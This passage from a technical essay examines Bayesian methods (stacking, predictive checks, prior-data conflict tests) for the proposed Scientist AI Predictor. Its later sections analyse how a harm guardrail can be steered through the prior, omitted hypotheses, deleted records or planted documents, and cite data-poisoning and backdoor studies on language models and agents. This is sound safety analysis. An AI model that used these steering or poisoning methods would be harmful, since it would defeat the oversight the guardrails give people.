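Choosing the weights by the log score for all three outcomes gives an estimate of harm nearly three times A's, but still far too low. Scoring only harm gives the right estimate here, but it means accepting B's bad forecasts of success. In the coin example, all these scores would lead to 0.5, because a combination of the two models can match the truth exactly.

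The weights also depend on which cases are available for scoring. In their reply to the commentators, Yao and colleagues say that ordinary leave-one-out scoring treats future cases as if they came from the same mix of situations as past ones. An analyst who knows how the mix will change can give more weight to the past cases that resemble future ones, but there may be no such cases when an agent first uses a new tool.

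The statistician Philip Dawid suggested scoring forecasts in the order the data arrive. Under suitable conditions, a forecaster can then guarantee an average score that approaches that of the best single model, whatever the data turn out to be. This guarantee holds without assuming that the data come from a true distribution, but the best single model may still predict a rare harm badly.

### Posteriors built for prediction

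Some newer methods keep a prior but change what the posterior is for. Let $Q$ be a set of weights over models or parameter values, and let $S(P, x)$ be the penalty for forecasting $P$ when $x$ occurs. *Generalized Bayes* chooses the $Q$ that minimizes

$$\eta \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[S(P_\theta, x_i)\big] + D(Q \,\|\, P_0)$$

The first term averages the individual models' total penalties over $Q$, and the second keeps $Q$ close to the prior. The number $\eta$ is a learning rate, as in SafeBayes. With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the result is the ordinary posterior. A user can choose another penalty, such as one less sensitive to outliers, but the weights still usually concentrate on one model.

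A *predictively oriented posterior* penalizes the combined forecast $P_Q = \int P_\theta\,dQ(\theta)$ instead. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define it as the minimizer of

$$\eta \sum_i S(P_Q, x_i) + D(Q \,\|\, P_0)$$

Suppose the coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses. With an even prior, log loss and $\eta = 1$, the ordinary posterior gives the 0.7 model more than 99.999% of the weight, while the predictively oriented posterior gives it 59.6%. The prior keeps this second weight slightly below the stacking value of 60%, an effect that vanishes as the number of tosses grows.

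McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and in large enough samples, their posterior predicts strictly better than generalized Bayes with the same score whenever some combination of the models beats any one model alone. If a combination can match the truth exactly, the forecast converges to the truth. If one of the models is true, the two methods perform about equally well. When even the best combination is wrong, some error remains however much data there is, and the forecast probabilities will generally not match the actual frequencies.

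McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a regression in which an effect is +2 for about half the observations and −2 for the rest. A model with one fixed effect is false, but a mixture of two such models is exactly right. Generalized Bayes concentrates on a single value, while the new posterior can represent both. They interpret the weight on a parameter value as the share of the data that the value describes best.

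Earlier versions came from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds a predictor's error on new data using its error on past data and its distance from a prior. According to McLatchie and colleagues, two such methods from 2020 and 2022 had a similar goal but used only the log score and had to approximate both the objective and the posterior. They also distinguish their method from Lai and Yao's *predictive variational inference* of 2024, which restricts $Q$ to a convenient family and can pull $Q$ towards the ordinary posterior as well as the prior. The version that pulls $Q$ towards the ordinary posterior is a compromise between predicting well and finding the best single parameter.

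The new posteriors are harder to compute because they have no explicit formula. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that standard methods can sample from. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of unknown curves.

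### Could Scientist AI use these methods?

The safety argument for Scientist AI requires a target with only one admissible answer to each query, which stacking does not always provide. Suppose two models agree on every past observation, but one predicts that a new tool will certainly cause harm and the other predicts that it will cause none. Any division of their combined weight gives the same score, so every probability of harm from zero up to that combined weight is optimal.

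A predictively oriented posterior removes this ambiguity by dividing the weight between the two models according to their prior odds, since any other division increases the distance from the prior without improving the score. With a convex penalty such as log loss, the whole objective has at most one minimum. The target would then be unique, but only given a choice of score and $\eta$ as well as of prior and models.

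Scientist AI is also meant to assess explanations, and a model's forecasts can be good even when its explanation is wrong. The stacked coin forecast is correct, but it suggests that some tosses come from a coin that favors heads and others from one that favors tails. That would be a good explanation if someone secretly chose between two such coins before each toss, but it would be false if there were a single fair coin. The toss results cannot distinguish these cases.

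In another comment on stacking, Luis Pericchi objected that statistics should provide good explanations as well as good predictions. The two aims can conflict even when the true model is available. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) notes that a simplified model can predict better than a true but complex one when data are limited. Stacking weights can also suggest a wrong explanation. Yao and colleagues' analysis of US Senate elections included two highly correlated measures of how voters' views compared with the candidates', and stacking gave almost no weight to any model that contained the first. A reader could conclude that this measure does not influence voters, but the other measure may have carried the same information.

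Scoring forecasts also requires known outcomes. Most entries in Scientist AI's dataset would be claims made by sources, so designers could check many forecasts of claims but far fewer forecasts of unverified facts. Weights chosen for predicting reported harm could be badly wrong for unreported harm.

The method is also awkward for a Predictor that must answer questions in many contexts. Bayes' rule can update an ordinary posterior with a new observation, but McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that theirs generally has no simple rule for calculating new weights from only the old weights and the new observation.

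Another option is to add combinations of models to the hypothesis space. For the coin, a program that chooses the 0.7 model with probability 0.6 before each toss, and the 0.2 model otherwise, assigns the tosses exactly the right probabilities. If the list includes this program, ordinary Bayesian averaging converges to it. Scientist AI's space of programs already contains such combinations in principle, so stacking would mainly help a machine that can run only a short list of models.

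Such a machine could keep the ordinary posterior for comparing theories and use stacking only for forecasts. Marco Ferreira suggested in his comment that if a model has a posterior probability near 1 but a much smaller stacking weight, it is probably closer to the truth than the others on the list but still misses something important. In the coin example, the 0.7 model has a posterior near 1 and a stacking weight of 0.6. Ferreira recommends looking at the individual observations that the favored model predicts worse than its rivals, since those observations may show what it lacks.

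## Tests for a wrong model and for a prior in conflict with the data

Ferreira's comparison reveals a fault only if another model on the list predicts some observations better. An analyst with one model, or with several that share a mistake, has to compare a model directly with the data. She can calculate how surprising the data would be if that model and its prior were both correct.

### The prior predictive check

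The statistician George Box popularized this idea in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He counted the prior as part of the model, because prior and likelihood together give a probability to every possible dataset before anyone collects one. For a parameter $\theta$ and data $y$, the joint probability splits into two factors:

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y)$$

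The factor $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the posterior, which analysts use for estimation. It is calculated assuming the model is correct, so it cannot show whether the model is adequate. The factor $p(y)$ is the marginal likelihood. Its values over all possible datasets form the *prior predictive distribution*, which Box used for criticism. The analyst computes this distribution before collecting the data, then adds up the probabilities of all datasets no more probable than the observed one. If this total, the *p-value*, is small, the data are surprising under the model.

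In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box applies the check to ten trials with a Beta(4, 16) prior, which has a mean of 20%. Three successes give a p-value of 0.42, which is no reason for doubt, but eight give 0.0013. After eight successes the posterior mean is 40%, far from both the prior mean of 20% and the observed rate of 80%, but nothing in the Bayes' rule calculation indicates a problem.

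Comparing the posterior probabilities of several models also can't show that all of them are wrong. Box imagines three models with posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If an unlisted fourth model is a thousand times as probable as the three combined, including it would reduce the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001. A predictive check on the third model could have shown that it fitted badly, and perhaps how, before anyone had thought of the fourth.

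### Checking the fitted model

A good likelihood can fail Box's check because of a poor prior, and an improper prior has no usable prior predictive distribution at all. Following Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984, many Bayesians therefore simulate from the fitted model instead. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe how this *posterior predictive check* works. The analyst draws a value of $\theta$ from the posterior, simulates a dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. She then compares some feature $T$ of the simulated datasets with the same feature of the real data, either on a graph or through the p-value

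$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern studied a more general version, in which the feature can depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data.

A check like this can expose a fault that the posterior does not show. In the earlier example with three outcomes, model A ends up with almost all of the posterior probability, even though it puts the harm rate at 0.1% and the true rate is 1%. Suppose ten of the first 1,000 observations are harms. Only about one in ten million datasets of that size simulated from A would contain ten or more harms, so an analyst who counts harms can tell that A's harm rate is wrong.

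### Ten observations that average 3.5

The choice between simulating from the prior and from the posterior can decide whether the analyst notices a problem. Suppose her prior for an unknown mean is $N(0, 1)$, and her ten observations, each with a known variance of 1, average 3.5.

The prior predictive distribution of the average is $N(0,\, 1 + 1/10)$. The observed average is 3.34 standard deviations from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.00085, so the data clearly conflict with the prior.

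The posterior has a mean of $35/11$, or 3.18, and a variance of $1/11$. The average of ten new observations therefore has a predictive mean of 3.18 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/11 + 1/10}$, or 0.44. The observed average of 3.5 is only 0.73 standard deviations above that mean, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.23. An analyst who ran only this posterior predictive check would see nothing wrong.

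She would miss the conflict because the posterior has already moved most of the way to the data, so averages simulated from it resemble the observed one. The posterior predictive p-value would fall below 5% only if the observed average exceeded 7.9, which is 7.5 standard deviations from what the prior predicted.

### Using the data twice

Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, blame this kind of leniency on an apparent "double use" of the data, first to fit the model and then to test it. One of their examples models four observations as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance, and the feature is the distance of their average from zero. An average far from zero also raises the estimated variance, which makes such averages less surprising under the fitted model. The posterior predictive p-value therefore never falls below 0.12, however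 far the average is from zero.

They propose to remove the tested feature's contribution from the posterior before simulating. If $t$ is the observed value of $T$, the *partial posterior* is

$$p(\theta \mid y \setminus t) \;\propto\; \frac{P_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{p(t \mid \theta)}$$

A related proposal, the conditional predictive p-value, fits the model using only a summary of the data, chosen to contain as much information about $\theta$ as possible without involving $T$. For the four observations, both proposals give the same p-value as the classical t-test. If the average is ten times the spread of the observations around it, that p-value is 0.0004, while the posterior predictive check gives 0.12.

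A simpler remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proves that under certain assumptions the p-values from such a check are calibrated, meaning that a correct model gets a p-value below 5% in 5% of cases. In one set-up with unlimited data, the held-out check always rejects a wrong model, while recalibrated versions of the posterior predictive check do not. But *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out that fitting the model to less data may make a fault harder to detect.

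*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) lists three ingredients of any predictive check: a distribution to simulate from, a feature, and a real dataset for comparison. For the ten observations, the feature is always the average. The held-out row is for the case where the first five observations and the last five both average 3.5.

| Check | Distribution of $\theta$ in the simulations | Predicted average (standard deviation) | One-sided p-value |
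|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive | prior | 0 (1.05) | 0.0004 |
| Posterior predictive | posterior from all ten | 3.18 (0.44) | 0.23 |
| Held-out | posterior from the first five | 2.92 (0.61) | 0.17 |
| Partial posterior predictive | posterior without the average | 0 (1.05) | 0.0004 |

The held-out check also misses the conflict, although it uses no observation twice, because five observations are enough to pull the posterior most of the way to 3.5. Using the data twice is therefore only part of the explanation. Any check that first updates the prior with data will tend to hide how much the prior had to change. The partial posterior predictive check detects the conflict because it removes the information in the average, which is all the information these data contain about the mean, and so leaves only the prior.

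Posterior predictive checks are more lenient for some features than for others. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showed in 2000 that, in large samples, the p-values cluster towards one half when the feature's expected value depends on the unknown parameter. The average has this property, but many measures of pattern or spread do not. The checks can also be too strict. According to *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014), a correct model can get a p-value below $\alpha$ with a probability as high as $2\alpha$.

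Gelman does not regard the crowding as a defect. In *Gelman at the PSA*, the philosopher Mayo (2016) quotes his reply that the model fits such a feature almost automatically. This is a fair answer if the analyst only wants to forecast the next ten observations, since her forecast is off by less than one standard deviation. It is less satisfactory if she wants to estimate the mean. If the true mean is 3.5, her 95% posterior intervals would contain it in only 83% of repeated studies, and the posterior predictive check would almost never reveal the problem.

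### Testing the prior separately

A failed prior predictive check does not show whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault. Evans and Moshonov (2006) distinguish these two cases in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*. The likelihood is at fault if the data are surprising under every value of $\theta$. A *prior-data conflict* occurs if some values of $\theta$ fit the data well but the prior gives them little probability.

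In Evans and Moshonov's procedure, the analyst tests the likelihood first. If it passes, she reduces the data to a *minimal sufficient statistic*, the shortest summary that keeps all the information about $\theta$. She then computes the prior predictive distribution of this summary and, under that distribution, the probability of a value no more probable than the observed one. Evans and Moshonov prove that, given the summary, the distribution of the rest of the data does not depend on the prior, so the rest of the data cannot be evidence against the prior. If the summary includes a part whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$, such as which of two instruments took a measurement, she uses the prior predictive distribution conditional on the observed value of that part.

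For the ten observations, the summary is the average, and the p-value is again 0.00085. The analyst can use the scatter of the observations around their average to test the assumed variance of 1. If the sample variance were 4, the p-value for the scatter would be about 0.00004, and the analyst would have to repair the likelihood before testing the prior.

She then has to decide whether the conflict matters. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the results with those from an uninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. A flat prior gives a posterior mean of 3.5 instead of 3.18. If the average stayed at 3.5, about 70 observations would reduce this difference to 0.05. The conflict would remain, because the p-value approaches 0.0005 as data accumulate, but it would have little effect on the posterior mean.

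This test cannot settle the earlier dispute between the analysts who started from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99). After 20 harmless trials, both priors have a p-value of 1, because no other result was more probable under either of them. With a fixed number of trials, Beta(1, 1) can never fail the test, because it makes every count of harms equally probable. Three harms in 20 trials would have counted against Beta(1, 99), giving it a p-value of 0.4%.

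The result can also depend on the stopping plan, as it did for Jeffreys' rule. The two engineers both saw 99 harmless trials followed by one harm. With a uniform prior, the p-value is 1 if the plan was to run 100 trials, but 0.01 if it was to continue until the first harm.

Later methods change how the analyst measures the conflict. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) uses a version of the p-value that does not depend on the scale of the summary. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) embeds the prior in a larger family. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) covers models that the analyst can simulate but whose likelihood she cannot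 calculate.

*Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a very wide prior can pass a test for conflict with the data and still distort the analysis. In the earlier comparison of two theories, the one that allowed any value between −1,000 and 1,000 would show no conflict with a measurement of 3, but the odds turned against it because its range was so wide.

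### When a neural network approximates the posterior

Scientists increasingly train neural networks to approximate posteriors. In *neural posterior estimation*, a program draws many values of $\theta$ from the prior and simulates a dataset for each. A network learns from these pairs to output the posterior for any dataset, and can then analyze new data almost instantly.

A wrong model causes an extra problem for networks trained this way. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such training, contrasts these networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method. If the sampler converges, it returns the exact posterior for the assumed model, even when the model is false. When a network receives data unlike its training data, its output can deviate from that posterior and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

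The ten observations show how a bad prior can cause this. If the training program draws means from $N(0, 1)$, only about one simulated dataset in 1,200 has an average at least 3.5 from zero. About four in 10,000 simulations would have an average of 3.5 or more, so the network has almost no examples from which to learn that the answer should be 3.18. The network is therefore least reliable on the data that reveal a conflict with the prior.

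One way to detect the problem is to estimate $p(y)$, also called the evidence, and see whether the real dataset is unusually improbable. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the evidence for biological models too complex for direct calculation. Another way is to use a neural network to compress each dataset to a short summary, then compare the summary of the real dataset with those of the simulated datasets.

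Compressing the data can discard the feature that would reveal a wrong model. Under the model for the ten observations, a network can compute the posterior from their average alone, so it can discard their scatter. Suppose the true variance is 4 instead of 1, and the true means follow the prior. A test at the 5% level that compares averages would detect the error in about 8% of datasets, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A test of the scatter would detect it in about 90%.

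If the Scientist AI Predictor's forecasts failed a check against new measurements, the designers would not know whether the posterior itself was wrong or the network had approximated it poorly. More training would help only with the second problem.

### Faults that no check can find

A check can reveal only faults that affect the chosen feature. In the earlier example of faulty batches, the engineer's model wrongly treats the ten trials in each batch as independent. The total number of harms in 1,000 batches agrees with her fitted model, so checking only the total would never reveal the fault. Counting the harms in each batch would reveal it, because the model gives a batch of ten harms a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ and the data contain about 30 such batches.

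Gelman and Shalizi therefore follow Mayo in asking how *severe* a test is, meaning how likely it was to detect an error if there was one. By this standard, the posterior predictive p-value of 0.23 for the average of 3.5 is weak evidence for the prior.

A check cannot detect a fault that affects only situations absent from the data, whichever feature of the data it uses. If two models differ only in their predictions about an agent's first use of a new tool, every feature of the data has the same distribution under both until the agent uses that tool, so every check gives the same result for both.

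Checks also cannot test beliefs about an unidentified quantity. The two analysts who disagree about whether the incident log is complete can have identical prior predictive distributions for the log. Checks can expose a prior that more data would eventually overcome, but they cannot test the parts of a prior that no amount of data of the same kind would change. They also cannot expose a prior that somebody built to agree with all the data observed so far.

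### What to do after a failed check

Bayes' rule moves probability among the hypotheses already under consideration, but it cannot add a new one. An analyst who replaces her model after it fails a check is therefore doing something other than conditioning on data. Gelman and Shalizi accept this and call the practice "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". They regard a model as a set of assumptions whose consequences the analyst deduces by Bayesian calculation. If those consequences disagree with the data, the analyst learns something about the assumptions, including the prior.

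Their example is a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. Gelman and his coauthor Gary King began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model did not fit, since bias before and after an election was much more closely related in states that had not redrawn their districts. With a revised model, they concluded instead that redistricting mainly reduced bias towards either party. Gelman and King had rejected the first model before they had an alternative, much as physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

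In a 1995 textbook that Gelman and Shalizi quote, Mark Schervish gives the orthodox reply that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, the hypothesis space should already contain every distribution the analyst is willing to entertain, so rejecting all of it would mean giving up probability models altogether. Some subjective Bayesians similarly see no need to test a prior that honestly expresses somebody's beliefs.

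The analyst with ten observations could have followed Schervish's advice by giving 90% of her prior to $N(0, 1)$ and 10% to the much wider $N(0, 100)$, in case her first guess was badly wrong. Bayes' rule alone would then have raised the probability of the wide component to 74%, and the posterior mean would have been 3.42 instead of 3.18. If she had given the wide component only 1%, its posterior probability would have been 21%. This approach works well for surprises the analyst can foresee, but she has to choose how much probability to set aside for them.

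Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model in advance. A catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" does not help, because it assigns no definite probability to the data. Box objected that a theory in which all possible assumptions are known from the start leaves no room for discovery. These replies are convincing for human statisticians. Schervish's position is stronger for an ideal reasoner whose hypothesis space contains every program, but a real machine must use a much smaller set of theories.

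Revising a model after seeing the data can count the data twice. If the analyst replaced her prior with $N(3.5,\, 0.1)$ because of the ten observations and then updated on them again, her posterior standard deviation would be 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a flat prior gives. Evans and Moshonov say that modifying a prior simply to avoid a conflict is hard to justify scientifically, and recommend collecting more data where possible. Another option is to prepare a sequence of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data and move along it until the conflict disappears, an approach that *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* attributes to Evans and Gun Ho Jang.

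Revising the prior or the hypothesis space would change Scientist AI's training target. The designers would have to decide which checks to run, what p-value counts as failure and what to change afterwards. They could write down these rules before training, as in the prepared sequence of priors, but the rules would not follow from the posterior they are meant to correct.

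## Deliberate steering through the prior, the hypothesis space and the data

Rules for revising a prior after a failed check help only if the fault shows up in the data. Someone who chooses the prior, the hypotheses or the data can build in a preferred answer that no predictive check will contradict. The result is still the true posterior given those choices, so a Predictor that matches it perfectly gives the answer that person wanted while being honest in the sense of Bengio and colleagues.

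### Changing the answer without changing the fit

Let $D$ be any dataset that might turn up, and let $y$ be an answer that the data do not contain. A joint prior over both factors into

$$P_0(y, D) = P_0(D)\,P_0(y \mid D)$$

The first factor is the marginal likelihood, which determines how surprising the data are, and the second is the posterior for $y$. A builder can keep the first factor and replace the second with any other conditional distribution $R(y \mid D)$. The product is still a valid prior and gives every possible dataset the same probability as before, but its posterior is now $R$.

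Suppose a company's agent has used its old tools 500 times without harm, and the company wants to give it a new tool. One theory is that the new tool has the same harm rate as the old ones, and another is that it causes harm 30% of the time. The priors below are all uniform over the old tools' harm rate and differ only in how they treat these two theories.

| Probability that the new tool is like the old ones | Probability of 500 harmless trials | Forecast of harm, old tools | Forecast of harm, new tool |
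|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1/501 | 0.20% | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 1/501 | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| 100%, other theory left out | 1/501 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

A guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the new tool under the first prior and permits it under the other two. Results from the old tools could not favor one of these priors over another, because each possible result has the same probability under all three.

Consistency tests would not detect the change either. The symbol $y$ can stand for a collection of unobserved answers, and $R$ can be any joint distribution over them. The answers then satisfy the rules of probability and every entailment, because they all come from one distribution.

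Econometricians study the same split because analysts often choose the second factor by convention rather than to steer the result. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) divides a prior into an "updatable" belief about the distribution of the data and a "non-updatable" belief about everything else, given that distribution. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) calls the second part unrevisable.

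This kind of steering can end once the answer becomes observable. If the agent uses the new tool and causes harm, the forecast under the 99.9% prior rises from 0.23% to about 4.3%, and the guardrail blocks the next use. But this correction doesn't happen if the harm goes unrecorded or is so severe that there is no next use.

### Shared mechanisms and the cost of exceptions

The design of Scientist AI partly constrains the second factor. Every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so a model cannot contain a separate law that applies only to the new tool.

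This requirement is weaker than it looks, because harm from any tool could follow a single function that has "uses the new tool" as an input. That input was always 0 in the past, so the records contain no evidence about what the function does when the input is 1. The requirement also does not determine which past variable a future one should resemble. A builder who wants approval can favor models in which adopting the new tool resembles a routine software update, while a critic can favor models in which it resembles giving patients an untested drug.

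A simplicity prior also limits steering if the builder has to use a fixed description language. Adding a 30-bit exception for the new tool makes a theory about a billion times less probable, so the builder cannot give most of the prior to a contrived exception. But a builder who wants the new tool to look safe needs no exception, because "new tools are like old ones" is already the shorter theory and so has a higher prior probability.

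A builder who also chooses the language has much more freedom to steer the result. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any course of action is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. A passive predictor is less vulnerable, but the result shows that requiring positive weights does little to restrict someone who picks the prior with a purpose.

### Leaving a hypothesis out

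Omitting a hypothesis is a cruder method. It fixes that hypothesis's posterior probability at zero, because no likelihood can raise a prior of zero. Unlike a change to the second factor, an omission can alter the probability of the data. If the omitted theory predicted the records much better than its rivals do, a predictive check might reveal the rivals' poor fit. The check would not reveal a poor fit in the example with the new tool, because both theories make the same predictions about the old tools.

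Bengio and colleagues require a positive probability for every causal model in the space, so a model can be excluded only by defining the space without it. They exclude some models this way, such as those in which a later event causes an earlier one. That restriction is easy to defend, but a builder could exclude another class of models with an equally short rule.

Requiring every theory to have a positive prior weight gives little practical protection against deliberate steering. Suppose each new observation is ten times as probable under a neglected theory as under its rivals. The theory reaches even odds after about three observations if its prior weight is one in a thousand, but needs a thousand observations if its weight is $10^{-1000}$. For a hazard that people observe only a few times, the smaller weight has almost the same effect as zero.

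A builder can also leave some harms out of $H$, the harmful event whose probability the guardrail estimates. The designers describe $H$ in words, and if their description covers deaths but not injuries, even a perfect forecast of $H$ does not measure the risk of injury. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of $H$ an important and very difficult normative question and do not try to resolve it.

### Why consequence-invariance does not protect the prior

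Consequence-invariance might seem to prevent steering, since it forbids favoring one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent. The formal definition uses rearrangements of the possible worlds. A permitted rearrangement $\sigma$ is reversible, leaves all past variables alone and preserves the prior probability of every event, so that $P_0(\sigma E) = P_0(E)$. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted $\sigma$,

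$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

whenever both queries are in the permitted family.

The posterior always satisfies this condition. A permitted rearrangement does not change the dataset $D_n$, so

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma(x \wedge y \wedge D_n))}{P_0(\sigma(x \wedge D_n))} = \frac{P_0(x \wedge y \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

The proof assumes nothing about $P_0$ except that $\sigma$ preserves it, so it works for any such prior, including one designed to favor an outcome. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

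In their own example, a whole number $z$ moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the step. If the forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. The prior over published forecasts is uniform, so swapping left and right everywhere is a permitted rearrangement. An invariant Predictor that leans right when $z = 3$ must therefore lean left equally strongly when $z = -3$. A Predictor steering $z$ towards 5 would lean right in both places, so the invariance condition rules it out. The condition still allows steering towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

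Suppose the prior is no longer uniform but certain of a particular pattern of forecasts: 75% for a step to the right when $z$ is below 5, 25% when it is above 5, and 50% at 5. Swapping left and right doesn't preserve this prior, because the swapped version favors −5, so the condition no longer requires equal treatment. Starting from 0, $z$ reaches 5 after ten steps on average and then tends to stay nearby. Every forecast is accurate, and the Predictor matches its posterior exactly.

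In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that puts all its weight on one self-consistent set of forecasts. They conclude that any definition of invariance the posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

Some protection against steering remains even when the prior over forecasts is slanted. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle, and after deployment a random offset makes the starting position uniform. Rearranging only the coin tosses behind that offset preserves the prior, whatever probabilities it assigns to published forecasts. An invariant Predictor cannot distinguish the offsets, so it cannot steer towards a particular position. This works because the random offset hides the target position from the Predictor. The past often determines much about real outcomes, and where it fixes an outcome completely, no permitted rearrangement can change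 it.

The condition is more useful as a rule for training code. An objective would violate it by giving Predictors a better score for bringing about one of two equally probable futures. A builder who wanted that future would have to make the prior favor it instead.

### Harm as the steered posterior measures it

The paper's definition of a dangerous Predictor cannot reveal a steered target, because it measures added harm under $P_n$. Suppose operators adopt the new tool if an answer is released and keep the old ones if it is withheld. If the 30% theory is true and the old tools' harm rate is 0.2%, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 215. Under the posterior from the 99.9% prior, releasing it multiplies those odds by about 1.15.

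The assumption of guardrail adequacy has the same weakness, because a posterior that understates a hazard can easily satisfy it. The assumption would protect people from a steered prior only if it referred to the real probability of harm, which nobody can compute from the posterior alone.

The argument that dangerous Predictors may be rare does not help either, because it applies only to coordinated departures from $P_n$. A Predictor that matches a steered $P_n$ does not depart from it, even though one change to the prior can shift thousands of answers in the same direction.

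Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a broad prior to be safe. They think few of the causal models in such a prior would contain the coordinated structure that a difficult, harmful plan needs. They also argue that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The Predictor's harm forecasts would also rise, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

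This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the posterior might assign high probability to a hidden schemer. It does not cover the new tool example, where the builder's prior includes no malicious agent but puts too much probability on new tools being like old ones. Asking for an explanation would produce the ordinary claim that the new tool is like the old ones.

### Selecting true records

A person who controls the data can steer the forecast without changing the prior. If somebody removes 25 of the 30 harms from the earlier 1,000 trials, an analyst with a uniform prior sees 5 harms in 975 trials and forecasts a 0.6% chance of harm instead of 3.1%. Each remaining record is true, so there is nothing for contextualization to mark as a mere claim.

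Recent experiments show that much smaller deletions can matter. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) showed that an attacker can move a posterior towards a chosen distribution by deleting or repeating true observations, assuming the analyst's model makes no allowance for an adversary.

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, applied the idea to decisions, using a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. Under their model, the expected health cost for a new home in one county was 2,188, slightly more than the 2,000 it would cost to remove the gas. Deleting seven homes, all in other counties, lowered the estimate to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Homes in other counties affected the estimate because the model uses data from every county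 to estimate each one.

In a second case, the researchers studied zinc in the soil at 152 sites along the river Meuse. The full data gave a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.66 for the effect of frequent flooding. After they deleted 20 sites, the interval was −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted sites were not simply the obvious outliers, so a reviewer looking for missing extremes might not have noticed the deletions.

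These results are close to a worst case. The attacker knew the data, the prior and the likelihood, and Naveiro and colleagues picked the radon county because the original decision was close. Nobody has shown that a similar attack could steer a posterior based on most of the written record. Bengio and colleagues believe that selecting data for this purpose would be hard, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They place such attacks outside the scope of their analysis.

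A large dataset is less reassuring for rare hazards, since only a handful of records may concern any given hazard. The paper's requirement that the data be informative does not help, because it applies in the limit of infinite data and allows any particular record to be missing from a finite dataset.

A Bayesian can in principle allow for selection by including hypotheses in which people withheld reports of harm. But if honest and biased selection explain the surviving records equally well, as with the incident log, the builder's choice of prior determines how probable biased selection is in the posterior, relative to honest selection.

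### Planting false records

An outsider who doesn't control the data collection may still be able to add documents to it. Large language models learn from public web pages, which almost anyone can write. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to introduce behavior that lasted through later training.

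*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that attackers may not need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become harder as datasets grow. Nearly the same number of planted documents affected models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times as much clean data. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat. Most of this work measured what chatbots write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether planted behavior can also survive in the actions of AI agents.

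Scientist AI would record a planted document as somebody's claim instead of learning to imitate it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partly protect the system, but not against attacks that affect the whole training distribution or the software that records documents this way.

The protection it gives depends on the prior over sources, as with the manufacturer's safety reports. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time. Ten planted documents that make the same claim then multiply the claim's odds by about a million if the prior treats them as independent sources, but only by four if it treats them as copies of one source. Nobody has yet tested a trained Predictor, so the experiments on language models don't settle which figure is closer to what one would use.

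### Reporting every answer that the data allow

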